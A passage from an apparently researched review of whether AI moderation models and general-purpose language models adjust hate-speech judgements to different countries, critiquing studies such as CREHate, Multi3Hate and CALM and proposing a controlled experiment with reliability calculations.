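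The American result doesn't favour local training either. The five "American" models were the same ones the researchers used for English tweets in general, and Perspective beat them all on that general sample. The US sample contained only 52 hateful tweets, so a few of them could have decided which model scored best.

Tonneau and colleagues also gave the tweets to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with one definition of hate speech and no mention of a country. It caught much of the hate in every language, but most of the tweets it flagged weren't hateful. It answered only yes or no, so its ranking of tweets can't be compared with the other models'. The study gives good evidence of uneven language coverage, particularly outside Europe. It can't show whether any model follows local norms, because all the tweets were labelled under the same global policy.

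### Topics, dates and transfer between languages

Data from different countries may also cover different subjects. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort the censored tweets by type. Hate speech and other harmful content was the largest category in Germany and France, and political content was the largest in India and Turkey. Russia had the highest shares of commercial and miscellaneous content, including gambling advertisements, so a model's "Russian" score partly reflects whether a tweet is about online betting.

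The date of the training examples also matters. The number of influential words peaked in 2017 for Russia and Turkey, 2018 for France and Germany, and 2019 for India. Yadav and colleagues note that this number rises with the number of censored tweets, so it is a rough guide to when each country's examples date from. For medical misinformation, a model trained on posts from the height of the pandemic may treat any mention of vaccines as suspicious, while one trained on posts from another period may not. If topic and date cause a difference between countries, it should shrink when the training data for each country cover the same topics and months.

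Bokaei and colleagues tested how well three factors predicted a model's performance in another language. They calculated each factor's rank correlation with the F1 score across the 182 pairs of training and test languages.

| Factor | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the two languages | 0.46 |
| Overlap in the years of collection | 0.35 |
| Difference in the number of hateful training examples | −0.19 |

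Linguistic similarity is the best-supported predictor, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other factors. Models trained on English, French, Spanish or German, which are fairly similar languages, did comparatively well on the other three. But the data for all four also came from the same earlier compilation and covered the same years, 2016 to 2023. Bokaei and colleagues correlated each factor with performance separately, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from the shared source. The 182 pairs also involve only fourteen datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 182 independent pairs would be.

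Differences in labelling may have mattered too. When the researchers trained one model on all fourteen datasets, its F1 on Persian was 64, 16 points lower than they could get by training on a single language. Persian made up only about 2% of the combined data, but sampling every language equally raised the score only to 67. Perhaps some datasets labelled posts as hateful that others would have labelled as merely offensive, so the pooled model couldn't match all the labels. Bokaei and colleagues list differences in annotation among the factors they only partly controlled.

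Their best evidence for local understanding comes from individual posts. The Urdu-trained model often did better on Bengali than the Bengali-trained model, especially on open slurs and religious attacks, but it frequently missed sarcasm that the Bengali-trained model caught. A Korean-trained model recognised subtle Chinese attacks on women, including one that relied on a story about a Tang emperor, while a Spanish-trained model missed them.

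Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared cultural cues may explain some of these cases. However, they picked the examples by hand, and a model can learn to recognise sarcasm from labelled Bengali posts without learning how Bengali speakers differ from others in judging it. Language coverage and the match between datasets better explain most of the study's results.

### Training on culture instead of violations

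One way to avoid these problems is to teach a model about a culture without showing it any moderation decisions. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) did this for eight cultures, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Turkish. The researchers took questions from international surveys of values, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, and each culture's typical answers. They used GPT-3.5 to generate conversations about them between an English-speaking character, Lily, and a character from the other culture, such as Abdul. They then removed irrelevant and repetitive opinions and used the remaining 41,000 examples to train a separate version of GPT-3.5 for each culture.

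The test set was nearly 49,000 items from existing datasets of hate speech, spam, threats and other content. The models beat GPT-4, then a much stronger system, in five cultures and came close in the other three. Average F1 rose from plain GPT-3.5's 0.37 to 0.51 for Arabic and from 0.45 to 0.69 for Chinese, but only from 0.59 to 0.60 for Portuguese.

Something in the training on conversations helped. This is better evidence for cultural training than a model outperforming others in a country after training on that country's violations. The conversations contained no moderation labels, so the models couldn't have learned a country's violation rate or its moderators' habits from them.

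Something other than local understanding may explain the higher scores. Of its two tasks, the Chinese model did much better at detecting spam (0.85) than biased speech (0.53), and a survey answer about pleasing one's parents has little to do with recognising spam. The training may also have made the models more willing to give a definite verdict. In a separate experiment, 24 people learned about a foreign culture by talking to either GPT-4 or one of the new models, and many complained that GPT-4 was vague and neutral. F1 depends on how readily a model flags content, so a more decisive model could score higher without any cultural insight. Comparing the Arabic model with the Korean one on Arabic posts would be a better test than comparing the Arabic model with GPT-4.

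In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia used a language model to replace names, places, festivals and other cultural references in an English safety dataset before translating the text into eight languages. In the version for India, for example, a request for another joke about Jews became a request for one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.

An adapted example stayed in the dataset only if a panel of language models gave it the same safety label as the original. This filter protects the data from errors, but it also removes the examples most useful for teaching local sensitivity. It would discard, for example, a joke that was harmless in its American form but hateful in its Indian one. A model trained on the final dataset can learn which groups people insult in India, but not where Indians and Americans would disagree about what is harmful.

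Cultural adaptation raised the average F1 across several benchmarks only slightly, from 81.7 with translation alone to 82.8. An earlier English-only model with the same underlying architecture scored 64.2, so training in more languages helped far more than adapting the content. Filtering out poor translations and inconsistent labels later added another point, about as much as cultural adaptation had. On RTP-LX, a benchmark that includes culturally specific toxic content, adaptation slightly lowered the score, from 90.4 to 89.9.

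## Do general-purpose language models adjust their judgement to the country?

A general-purpose language model is trained on text from many countries, so a platform may not need a separate model for each country. A moderator can name the country in the prompt instead. If the model's training captured how Singaporeans and Americans differ, its verdicts on the same post should differ in the same way. The CREHate ratings make this fairly easy to check because people in five countries judged the same posts.

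GPT-4 changed some answers when researchers named a country, but the new answers were no closer to the views of that country's raters. The general-purpose models discussed below date from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much more capable, so their predecessors' accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

### Whose labels did GPT-4 match?

Lee and colleagues gave all 1,580 posts to a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and four other models. They gave each model a definition of hate speech and asked it to choose between "hate" and "non-hate". They worded the question five ways, each with the two answers in both orders, and averaged the results over the ten prompts. The table shows how often two of the models matched each country's majority label when the prompt named no country.

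| Labels from | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 70.6% | 80.6% | 10.0 |
| UK | 72.5% | 79.7% | 7.2 |
| South Africa | 69.3% | 78.0% | 8.8 |
| Australia | 72.4% | 78.0% | 5.6 |
| Singapore | 71.9% | 74.7% | 2.7 |

GPT-4 matched the American labels best and the Singaporean ones worst. It outperformed GPT-3.5 for every country, by ten points on the American labels but less than three on the Singaporean ones. Google's Flan-T5, by contrast, matched the American labels worst, though its match rate varied only from 67.5% to 68.6% across the countries.

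Unfamiliar references can't fully explain why GPT-4 matched Singaporean labels poorly. On posts from the older, mostly American collection, it matched 82.1% of American labels and 75.3% of Singaporean ones. The gap was slightly smaller on the posts Lee and colleagues gathered from the other four countries (78.2% against 73.5%).

Another possible reason is that Singaporean raters agreed with each other least, which makes their majority labels noisier and harder for any model to match. To check this, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all of a country's raters agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the unanimous American labels and 87.1% of the unanimous Singaporean ones, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

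But these two percentages come from different sets of posts. If raters in both countries unanimously gave a post the same verdict, GPT-4 was either right for both countries or wrong for both. The gap must therefore come from posts that divided raters in only one country, plus any on which the two countries unanimously gave opposite verdicts. Singapore's unanimous posts may have included more that are hard to classify.

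### What changed when the prompt named a country

Lee and colleagues then added a country to each of the ten prompts. One version asked GPT-4 whether a post was hate "in Australia", and another told it to consider itself "a very typical person" there. Between 6.5% and 8% of its answers changed, but its accuracy on the named country's labels didn't rise in any of the five cases.

The last column of this table is the average accuracy when the prompt named one of the other four countries.

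| Labels from | No country named | Right country named | Wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 79.66% | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| US | 80.64% | 80.26% | 79.76% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 77.95% | 77.68% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 77.44% | 77.35% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 73.27% | 73.31% |

For Singapore, accuracy fell by about 1.4 points, or 22 posts. If 7% of the answers changed, or about 111, GPT-4 must have corrected about 44 and made about 66 wrong, because each change either corrected a mistake or created one. Naming Singapore therefore moved GPT-4's judgements away from Singaporean opinion more often than towards it.

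Naming any country seems to have made GPT-4 slightly less accurate overall, so the fairest test is to compare naming the right country with naming a wrong one. On average, GPT-4 was 0.2 percentage points more accurate with the right country, or about three posts out of 1,580. For Singapore, it was no more accurate with the right country than with the wrong ones.

If GPT-4 had tracked the countries' labels perfectly, its advantage would have been 21.2 points, because two countries' labels differ 21.2% of the time on average. No model could achieve this in practice, since much of the disagreement is noise from having only five raters per country. A realistic target is far lower, but GPT-4's 0.2 points is still close to zero. Its answers changed with the country, but the changes barely matched the differences between the countries' labels.

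Lee and colleagues suggest that background information about a country, or different prompts, might work better than its name alone.

### The same posts, the opposite conclusion

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, used the same posts and reached a more encouraging conclusion. They told the model where a post came from, for example with the sentence "The following statement was made in Singapore", and then asked whether the post was hateful. Given the location, the largest version of Flan-T5 agreed better with the named country's raters for all five countries. GPT-3.5's results varied more between countries, and it remained closer to raters in the US, the UK and Australia than to those in South Africa and Singapore. Masud and colleagues recommend that platforms add location to their prompts.

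The two studies tested different models, and Masud and colleagues didn't use GPT-4. Flan-T5 had more room to improve because it had matched far fewer labels in the earlier tests. Masud and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 may have responded differently because GPT-3.5's training included human feedback.

The prompts also differed. Lee and colleagues mostly asked models how somebody in a given country would judge a post, whereas Masud and colleagues told them where it was written. Most CREHate posts came from the mostly American collection, so "made in Singapore" was probably false for most of them.

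The measures differed too. Lee and colleagues used accuracy, while Masud and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose raters call 45 of 100 posts hateful. A model that flags 15 posts, 12 of them correctly, matches the raters on 64 posts. If it flags 45 posts, 27 of them correctly, it still matches them on 64. But chance agreement falls from 0.535 to 0.505, so kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.27. If a model flags few posts, a cue that only makes it flag more can therefore look like an improvement.

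Something like this seems to have happened in another of Masud and colleagues' experiments. They prefaced each post with a statement that a person of a certain gender, religion or other background had labelled it hateful. Every post got such a statement, hateful or not, so the statements couldn't help Flan-T5 tell the posts apart. Yet its kappa against the overall majority labels rose from 0.30 with no cue to between 0.39 and 0.46 with these statements. It was 0.42 whether the imaginary rater was male, female or non-binary.

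The most likely explanation is that Flan-T5 normally flagged too few posts and the statement made it flag more. Naming a country may also have made it flag more. Masud and colleagues report results only for the matching country, so we can't tell whether "made in Singapore" brought Flan-T5 closer to Singaporean raters than "made in Australia" would have.

*Hate Personified* also gives standardised effect sizes for the gains, ranging from about 0.7 for the UK to 1.5 for South Africa. These divide a change by how much the results vary, so a small but consistent gain can have a large effect size. Overall, the paper is good evidence that a country cue can change a model's answers, but weak evidence that its answers reflect what people in that country think.

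### How much can wording do by itself?

Masud and colleagues also gave Flan-T5 made-up annotator votes on posts from the HateXplain dataset. Without any votes, it called 56% of the posts hateful. When the prompt stated that 100% of annotators had labelled a post hateful, the share rose to 81%.

Prompts with the same meaning could have very different effects. Flan-T5 classified 44.5% of posts as hateful when the prompt stated that 0% of annotators had labelled the post hateful, but only 11% when it stated that 100% had labelled it non-hateful. The word "hateful" in the prompt evidently affected the model's answers regardless of what the sentence meant.

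GPT-3.5 improved when the prompt named the language of a post, even though the language was obvious from the post. Its kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on Arabic posts and from 0.24 to 0.37 on Hindi ones. It did much worse when the whole prompt was translated. With a translated prompt that didn't name the language, its kappa on Arabic posts was only 0.14, partly because it gave no usable answer for 222 of the 500 posts and the researchers reduced the score for this.

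Results from role-play prompts are also hard to interpret. Masud and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's agreement with the overall majority labels (kappa) was 0.61 when they asked it to suppose it was liberal and 0.48 when they asked it to suppose it was conservative. Because they didn't compare the answers with separate labels from liberals and conservatives, the lower figure could mean that GPT-3.5 imitated conservatives badly, or that it imitated them well and conservatives disagree with the majority more often than liberals do.

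Averaging over several prompts can limit the effects of wording and answer order. Bui and colleagues did this when they tested models on the memes in *Multi3Hate*, using three wordings, each with the answers in both orders. Given the Hindi versions of the memes, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 57.8% of the Chinese raters' labels on average, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points across the six prompts. Its average accuracy varied much less than that between countries. A researcher who tried only one prompt could easily have mistaken the effect of its wording for a cultural preference.

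### Memes in five languages

Bui and colleagues tested five large models that accept images on memes in five languages, with two ways of presenting the caption, which gave 50 combinations. The model matched the American labels best in 42 of them. It matched the Indian labels worst in 30 and the Chinese labels worst in 19.

A company's home country didn't determine whose labels its model matched best. When Qwen2-VL, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, judged the Chinese versions of the memes, it matched about 67% of the American labels and 60% of the Chinese ones.

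Some of this apparent preference for American views may just be leniency. American raters called fewer memes hateful than raters in any other country, so a model that rarely flags anything will match them best. The table compares two of the models with a hypothetical program that never calls a meme hateful.

| Labels from | Program that never flags | InternVL2, Hindi memes | GPT-4o, English memes |
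|---|---|---|---|
| US | 49% | 48.4% | 75.8% |
| Mexico | 45% | 46.4% | 69.2% |
| Germany | 41% | 42.4% | 72.2% |
| India | 40% | 43.2% | 63.1% |
| China | 37% | 40.9% | 68.7% |

InternVL2's results are close to the imaginary program's. It matched Americans best, but probably because it called hardly any of the Hindi memes hateful. GPT-4o was far more accurate in every country. Leniency can't explain most of that accuracy, but it could explain part of the gap between countries.

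That gap was wider for larger models. Bui and colleagues compared smaller models with models from the same families that had more than 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.6% on the American labels, but only from 58.0% to 59.1% on the Indian labels. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on the CREHate posts followed a similar pattern. Stronger models therefore may not match every country equally well, though these are only two comparisons of older models, and current ones may behave differently.

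Writing the prompt in a country's main language didn't reliably help models adjust their judgement to that country. Switching from English to Hindi prompts raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the Indian labels by 5.1 points, but it also raised accuracy on the German labels by 6.1 points and on the Chinese labels by 6.5. Because the improvement wasn't specific to India, it isn't good evidence that the Hindi prompts brought out Indian norms.

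Naming the country in the prompt usually lowered accuracy. When Bui and colleagues named Germany in the prompts for the German memes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.0 points on the German labels and 0.7 points on the American ones. When they named the US in the prompts for the English memes, its accuracy fell by 1.2 points on the American labels and by 3.1 to 4.2 points on the other countries' labels. This is a small sign of tracking, because GPT-4o moved slightly towards American opinion relative to the others, but it didn't do the same for Germany or Mexico.

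### Memes from six language communities

The captions in *Multi3Hate* were originally in English, so they may leave out much of what makes memes hard for outsiders to understand. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used existing sets of memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They credit the German set to Bui and colleagues, who made *Multi3Hate*, so it may not be as local as the rest.

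The paper concludes that prompts in the memes' own language significantly improve detection, but its results don't support this for models given no examples first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average F1 across the six languages rose only from 0.663 with English prompts to 0.671 with native-language ones. GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.621 to 0.553, and three other models' scores also fell. Only InstructBLIP, the weakest model with English prompts, improved substantially.

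GPT-4o mini did especially badly with Arabic prompts, where its F1 fell from 0.655 to 0.316. Wang and colleagues found that native-language prompts tended to make the model react to individual words, such as slang or aggressive language, even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic. Only 13% of the Arabic memes were hateful, so a model that flags too readily will wrongly flag many harmless ones.

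Giving a model one example of each label helped more, particularly if the model was weak to begin with. InstructBLIP's F1 with English prompts rose from 0.314 to 0.583, while Gemini's hardly changed. Native speakers had chosen the examples to represent their culture, but examples also show a model what the task is and how to answer. Wang and colleagues didn't compare these examples with culturally unrelated ones, so the gains may have had little to do with culture.

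Translating the captions generally lowered performance. In one Arabic meme, a person complains during an argument that a partner "made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, like saying somebody has put you off dating. The literal English translation combines "hate" with a protected group, and the model wrongly flagged it. Wang and colleagues translated only the captions, not the text inside the images, so a mismatch between the two could also have contributed to the errors.

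The translation results are useful to platforms that translate everything into English before moderating it. They can't show whether a model adjusts to a country, because each meme has only one set of labels.

### One model on TikTok in three countries

Accuracy can also differ between countries without any cultural cause, as Saffari and Pierri (2026) show for France, Italy and Sweden in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*. They wanted to measure how many harmful videos TikTok shows to users of different ages. Before using a model to label thousands of videos, they compared four models' labels with those of native speakers on 100 videos from each country.

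Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. For each video, it received eight frames, the description and a transcript. The table gives its precision (the share of flagged videos that the native speakers considered harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful videos that it flagged). The last column gives the kappa between the two native speakers before they discussed their disagreements.

| Country | Harmful videos, approx. | Precision | Recall | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, two people |
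|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Sweden | 33% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Italy | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Gemini might seem to understand Italian norms much better than French ones. But precision depends on how common harmful videos are. In Italy, Gemini flagged 60% of the harmful videos, and its precision implies that it also flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. If it had flagged videos at those same rates in France, where only 20% were harmful, its precision would have been

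(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.50,

exactly the French figure. The same calculation gives 0.67 for Sweden, close to the actual 0.62.

How common harmful videos were in France can't explain why Gemini missed two thirds of them, because recall doesn't depend on how common they are. The kind of harm may have mattered, since dangerous stunts and challenges were the largest category in France, while nudity and sexually suggestive content dominated in Italy and Sweden. The recall figure for France is also imprecise, because it rests on only about 20 harmful videos.

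Another explanation Saffari and Pierri offer for the low agreement in France is that the two French annotators often disagreed with each other. In all three countries, Gemini's kappa was between 69% and 74% of the kappa between the two human annotators, so by that comparison it did about equally well in each.

All the prompts contained the same summary of TikTok's guidelines and named no country, and the videos differed between countries. The results therefore show how reliably Gemini annotated videos in each country, not whether it adjusted its judgement to the country.

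They also give little information about medical misinformation, because the guidelines put harmful misinformation in the same category as fake engagement and other deception. Khan and colleagues' test with changed place names is more relevant, but it measured what a model would write, not how it would judge a claim.

### Training a model to use the country

If naming a country in the prompt isn't enough, training might teach a model how judgements differ between countries. Lee and colleagues tried this with small models, repeating each post in the training data once per country, with that country's tag at the start and that country's label. Compared with training a separate model for each country, this raised F1 for one of the models, Twitter-RoBERTa, from 67.5 to 73.5 on the Singaporean labels and from 74.3 to 79.5 on the British ones.

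The model may have learned how the countries differ, but it also had five times as many labelled examples as each separate model. The extra examples could have helped even if the model learned nothing from the tag, because the countries' labels agree on most posts.

A much larger system, described in *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), has since achieved higher accuracy on the CREHate posts. It is built on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The system processes a text's meaning separately from explicit cultural references, such as idioms and titles, and from subtler signals, such as tone and formality. It then combines the three and can revise an answer that seems inconsistent with the culture it has inferred.

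CALM's accuracy ranged from 81.4% on the Singaporean labels to 85.3% on the American ones, and averaged 83.7%. The gap between its best and worst countries was 3.9 points, compared with 6.0 for GPT-4. Accuracy rose most on the Singaporean labels, by 6.7 points.

Shen and colleagues credit CALM's cultural design for its results, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that design. They compared CALM, which has a trained classification layer, with Lee and colleagues' older results for GPT-4, which had no training on the task. They didn't include Qwen3-32B with ordinary training on the same labels in the comparison. Performance fell when they removed parts of CALM one at a time, but that was on a different dataset, which tests knowledge of customs such as festivals and food.

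CALM's average also isn't high enough to prove that it adjusts to the country. Imagine a model that gives each post a single verdict for the whole world and always sides with most of the five countries. It would match all five countries on the 56.2% of posts where they agree, four on the 25.5% where one stands alone, and three on the remaining 18.3%. Its average accuracy would be

0.562 + 0.8 × 0.255 + 0.6 × 0.183 = 0.876.

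That is almost four points higher than CALM's average, from a model that ignores the country completely.

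## What experiment would separate local understanding from training artefacts?

Researchers would ask people in several countries to label the same training posts, then train one model on each country's labels. The people and the models would judge a new set of posts, to test whether the models differ on the same posts as the people. Control models would help show the source of any match, and altered versions of the posts would show whether the models respond to meaning or only to telltale words.

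Lee and colleagues did part of this when they trained separate small models on each country's CREHate labels. But they compared F1 scores, which don't show whether the differences between the models matched the differences between the countries.

### Judging the same posts

Let h(i, c) be the share of raters in country c who call post i a violation, and m(i, c) the log-odds that country c's model gives the post. The regression is

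m(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + β × h(i, c) + γ × home(i, c) + error.

Here a(i) is how bad the models find the post on average, and b(c) is how strict country c's model is overall. The home term is 1 if the post comes from country c and 0 otherwise, so γ measures a flat boost for home posts. Tracking is β. With two countries, subtracting one equation from the other gives

m(i, 1) − m(i, 2) = b(1) − b(2) + β × [h(i, 1) − h(i, 2)] + γ × [home(i, 1) − home(i, 2)] + error,

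which is the regression from the four-post example with a home term added.

With more countries, the regression compares each country with the average for the same post. Suppose 80%, 50% and 20% of raters in three countries object to a post, and the three models' log-odds are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. The human deviations from the average are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the models' are +0.6, 0 and −0.6. The slope for this post alone is (0.18 + 0 + 0.18) / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 2, so an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of raters who object goes with an increase of 0.2 in log-odds.

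One way to test β is to pair the models with the wrong countries' raters and see whether the slope falls. This requires at least four countries, and five would be better. Two countries allow only two pairings, so the correct one would have the highest slope half the time by chance. Five countries allow 120 pairings, which reduces that chance to less than 1%.

This regression rules out a difference in strictness, a flat home boost, and the possibility that one country's posts are more blatant. But it also discards real differences in strictness between countries. In CREHate, Lee and colleagues found that eight of the ten pairs of countries differed significantly in how many of the same posts they called hateful. A model could reproduce that difference through local understanding, or just because its training data contained more violations.

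Models may be more confident on familiar text, which would raise their harm scores for violating home posts and lower them for harmless ones. The regression doesn't rule this out, but adding an interaction between home and the post's average human rating would account for most of the effect. The regression also doesn't show whether the models learned local meanings or a list of local words.

A positive β also doesn't mean that a country's model is any better than one worldwide score. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, devised a measure that helps here. They had ten language models answer a survey of values in the role of an average person from each of 20 countries. The models came closest to India's real answers, but India happens to lie near the global average, and the models' answers for every country tended towards the middle. The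 researchers therefore calculated

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country.

A program that always gave the global average would have a ratio of 1. The models' ratio was 1.99 for the US but only 1.02 for India, and it was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries.

One would first have to calibrate the harm scores, then average each distance over all the posts before dividing, because many posts have a distance near zero. Noise in the human ratings adds to both distances and pulls the ratio towards 1, so a ratio near 1 may only mean that there were too few raters.

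### Labels and control models

If annotators in every country label the same training posts, the models can't differ because of differences in the posts' topics, year or filtering. Bokaei and colleagues could only partly control for these differences between countries' posts.

Raters who judge the same posts may still not be comparable across countries, so their demographics need separate attention. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries, set quotas in each region: no more than 60% men or 60% women, no more than 60% aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% aged 50 or over. All the countries should also use the same recruitment platform and written policy, and no test post should appear in any round of training.

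The experiment should also control for the news used in training. Each country's model should train on the same number of articles, of similar length and from the same months, so that the amount of news can't explain the results. Researchers should then pool all the articles, split them at random into equal sets, and train a second group of models on those sets. These models would train on as much news as the first group, but none would train mainly on one country's news. If they track local judgement as well as the first group does, the first group's performance doesn't come from training on national news.

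A two-by-two comparison separates the effect of the news from the effect of the labels. "Pooled" news is an equal mix from every country, and "pooled" labels are the average of all the countries' labels. The slopes in this table are invented.

| | Local labels | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local news | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Pooled news | 0.26 | 0 |

With pooled news and pooled labels, every country gets the same model, so the slope is zero apart from random variation between training runs. In this example, local news adds 0.05 to the slope by itself and 0.04 on top of local labels, while local labels add about 0.25 with or without local news. The models would be tracking local judgement, but they would have learned to do so almost entirely from the labels.

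Only the news differs in the top right cell, so that cell matters most for testing Chan and colleagues' idea that a media diet can adapt a model to a culture. Feng and colleagues ran a version of this test with partisan text and found mostly small effects.

The experiment would also be worth repeating with each country's ordinary moderation data. If γ is large with that data but near zero with the shared training posts, the way platforms collect their data produces the home boost.

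None of these controls can show how a model uses what it has learned. A model trained on Australian labels might learn that Australians object to a certain word and raise its score whenever the word appears. That would produce a positive β on ordinary posts.

### Swapping names and groups

The simplest check is to change only the name in a sentence. Suppose adding the name of a locally controversial family to a threat raises the model's log-odds of harm from 2 to 3. If the model is only reacting to the name, adding it to a message of support should also raise the log-odds by 1, say from −3 to −2, so the difference between the two increases is 0. If the model uses the name to interpret the threat, the message of support should stay near −3, and the difference is about 1. Raters in every country need to judge each version, since the name may change their opinions too.

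*SEAHateCheck* supplies much of the material. For each of four languages (Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese), it has 655 sentence templates with gaps for a group or a slur. The templates cover 22 tests, including threats, negated hate, and counter-speech that quotes hate to condemn it. Local experts filled in the groups, using each country's laws as a guide. For instance, people living with HIV are a protected group in the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam but not in those for Indonesia and Thailand.

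Some evidence supports swapping groups. In the Singaporean comments that Ferrara analysed, the targets of hate varied more between languages than the ways commenters presented them as a threat. However, the labelling models agreed at best only moderately with human raters (a kappa of about 0.42).

The results from *SEAHateCheck* suggest that models commonly rely on telltale words. Before any extra training, models did well on slurs and direct threats and worst on counter-speech, which repeats hateful words to oppose hate. Training on hate speech from social media helped, but many models still did worse than chance on counter-speech. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models without extra training, had an F1 between 80 and 89 in the four languages. Newer models may do better.

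These sentences can't measure local sensitivity as they stand. The team kept a test case only if all three native speakers gave it the intended label, and nobody from the other countries rated it. Agreement was therefore very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance) of 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the real tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' study. The experiment would have to restore the disputed cases and have raters from every country judge them.

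A model could pass the swap test by learning combinations of words, such as a particular name next to a particular verb, so the next step is to remove those words.

### The same meaning in other words

The meme caption about New Year in Cologne, which only German raters considered hate speech, contains no insult. A writer could also remove the explicit mentions of New Year and Cologne, for example with "ready for the 31st, right by the cathedral". If Germans still recognise the reference and object to it, a model that understands it should still give the caption a high score. An advertisement for New Year hotel deals in Cologne mentions both but doesn't carry the same meaning, so it should score low.

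This rules out dependence on those particular words but not memory of similar posts, because the events of 2015 have been in the news for years.

Posts about events after the training date would better test whether a model is relying on memory. Researchers would first show the posts to the models without any explanation. If the home model already scores them higher than the other models, it is probably reacting to style, familiar names or the topic. Researchers would then give every model the same short, neutral account of what happened. If the German model's scores then shift further towards German opinion than the other models' scores, it can't be repeating what it read about that event. It may be extrapolating from similar past events, but local moderators presumably do that too.

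### Asking what the post means

For each post, people and models should also answer a few factual questions, such as who the target is and which event the post refers to. If β is just as large on posts whose references the model gets wrong, the tracking doesn't come from knowing the references.

It's worth testing people's comprehension as well as asking whether they understood. All the comments in *D3CODE* were in English, and participants could answer that they didn't understand one. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps people who are more confident in their English are more willing to admit confusion.

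*AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both their knowledge of customs and how respectfully they responded to requests about them. It used about 4,800 descriptions of customs from 22 countries. For each one, a language model wrote about five multiple-choice questions and five requests that invite a model to disparage the custom. For all seven models, the correlation between accuracy on a custom and the respectfulness of responses about it was close to zero.

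That doesn't yet show that the models fail to use what they know. Average accuracy ranged only from 81% to 94%, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to find. In another, stronger test, the researchers gave the models false information about the customs, and accuracy dropped sharply while respectfulness didn't.

But a response can be polite about a custom without drawing on any knowledge of it. When Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on examples about Chinese customs, its respect score rose by 12.6 points for China and by 12.0 on average across all 22 countries, with almost no change in accuracy. This looks more like a general increase in politeness than the use of local knowledge.

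False information should reveal more about harm scores. Suppose the prompt falsely describes "abbos" as a football club's affectionate nickname. A model that relies on the word's meaning should then lower its score for a post complaining about special treatment for abbos. If the score doesn't change, the model may be reacting to the word itself, or it may have detected that the explanation was false. Testing it with correct explanations of slurs absent from its training data would help distinguish these possibilities.

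### Why the human differences are hard to measure

All of this depends on knowing how two countries' judgements differ, and the difference between two noisy averages is noisier than either.

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between posts, not from the luck of which raters took part. Suppose each country's average ratings have a reliability of 0.85, and the two countries' averages correlate at 0.75. Put both on a scale where the variance is 1. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.50. Chance contributes 0.15 in each country, or 0.30 in total, which leaves 0.20 of real variance. The reliability of the difference is

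0.20 / 0.50 = (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40.

Subtracting one country's ratings from the other's removes what they have in common, which is most of the real variance, and keeps the noise from both. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the general formula and notes that the difference's reliability falls to zero as the correlation between the countries approaches the average of their two reliabilities. The formula assumes that chance errors in the two countries are unrelated. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* questions that assumption for test scores in general, but it seems reasonable here because different people rate in each country.

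Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain how this limits correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

A perfect model would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, so the observed correlation would be √0.40, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be nearly 80% of that maximum, though a researcher might call it mediocre. Noise in the predictor reduces the slope even more, shrinking β in the two-country regression to 40% of its real value, so researchers should correct β for reliability before interpreting it.

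### How many raters, and which posts?

Agreement within the five CREHate countries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.40. If we treat that as the reliability of a single rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1)).

Eight or nine raters are then enough to reach 0.85. About seven would be enough in the US, where raters agreed more, while Singapore would need eleven. The table keeps the real similarity between the two countries fixed and changes only the number of raters.

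| Raters per country | Reliability of each average | Reliability of the difference | Highest correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

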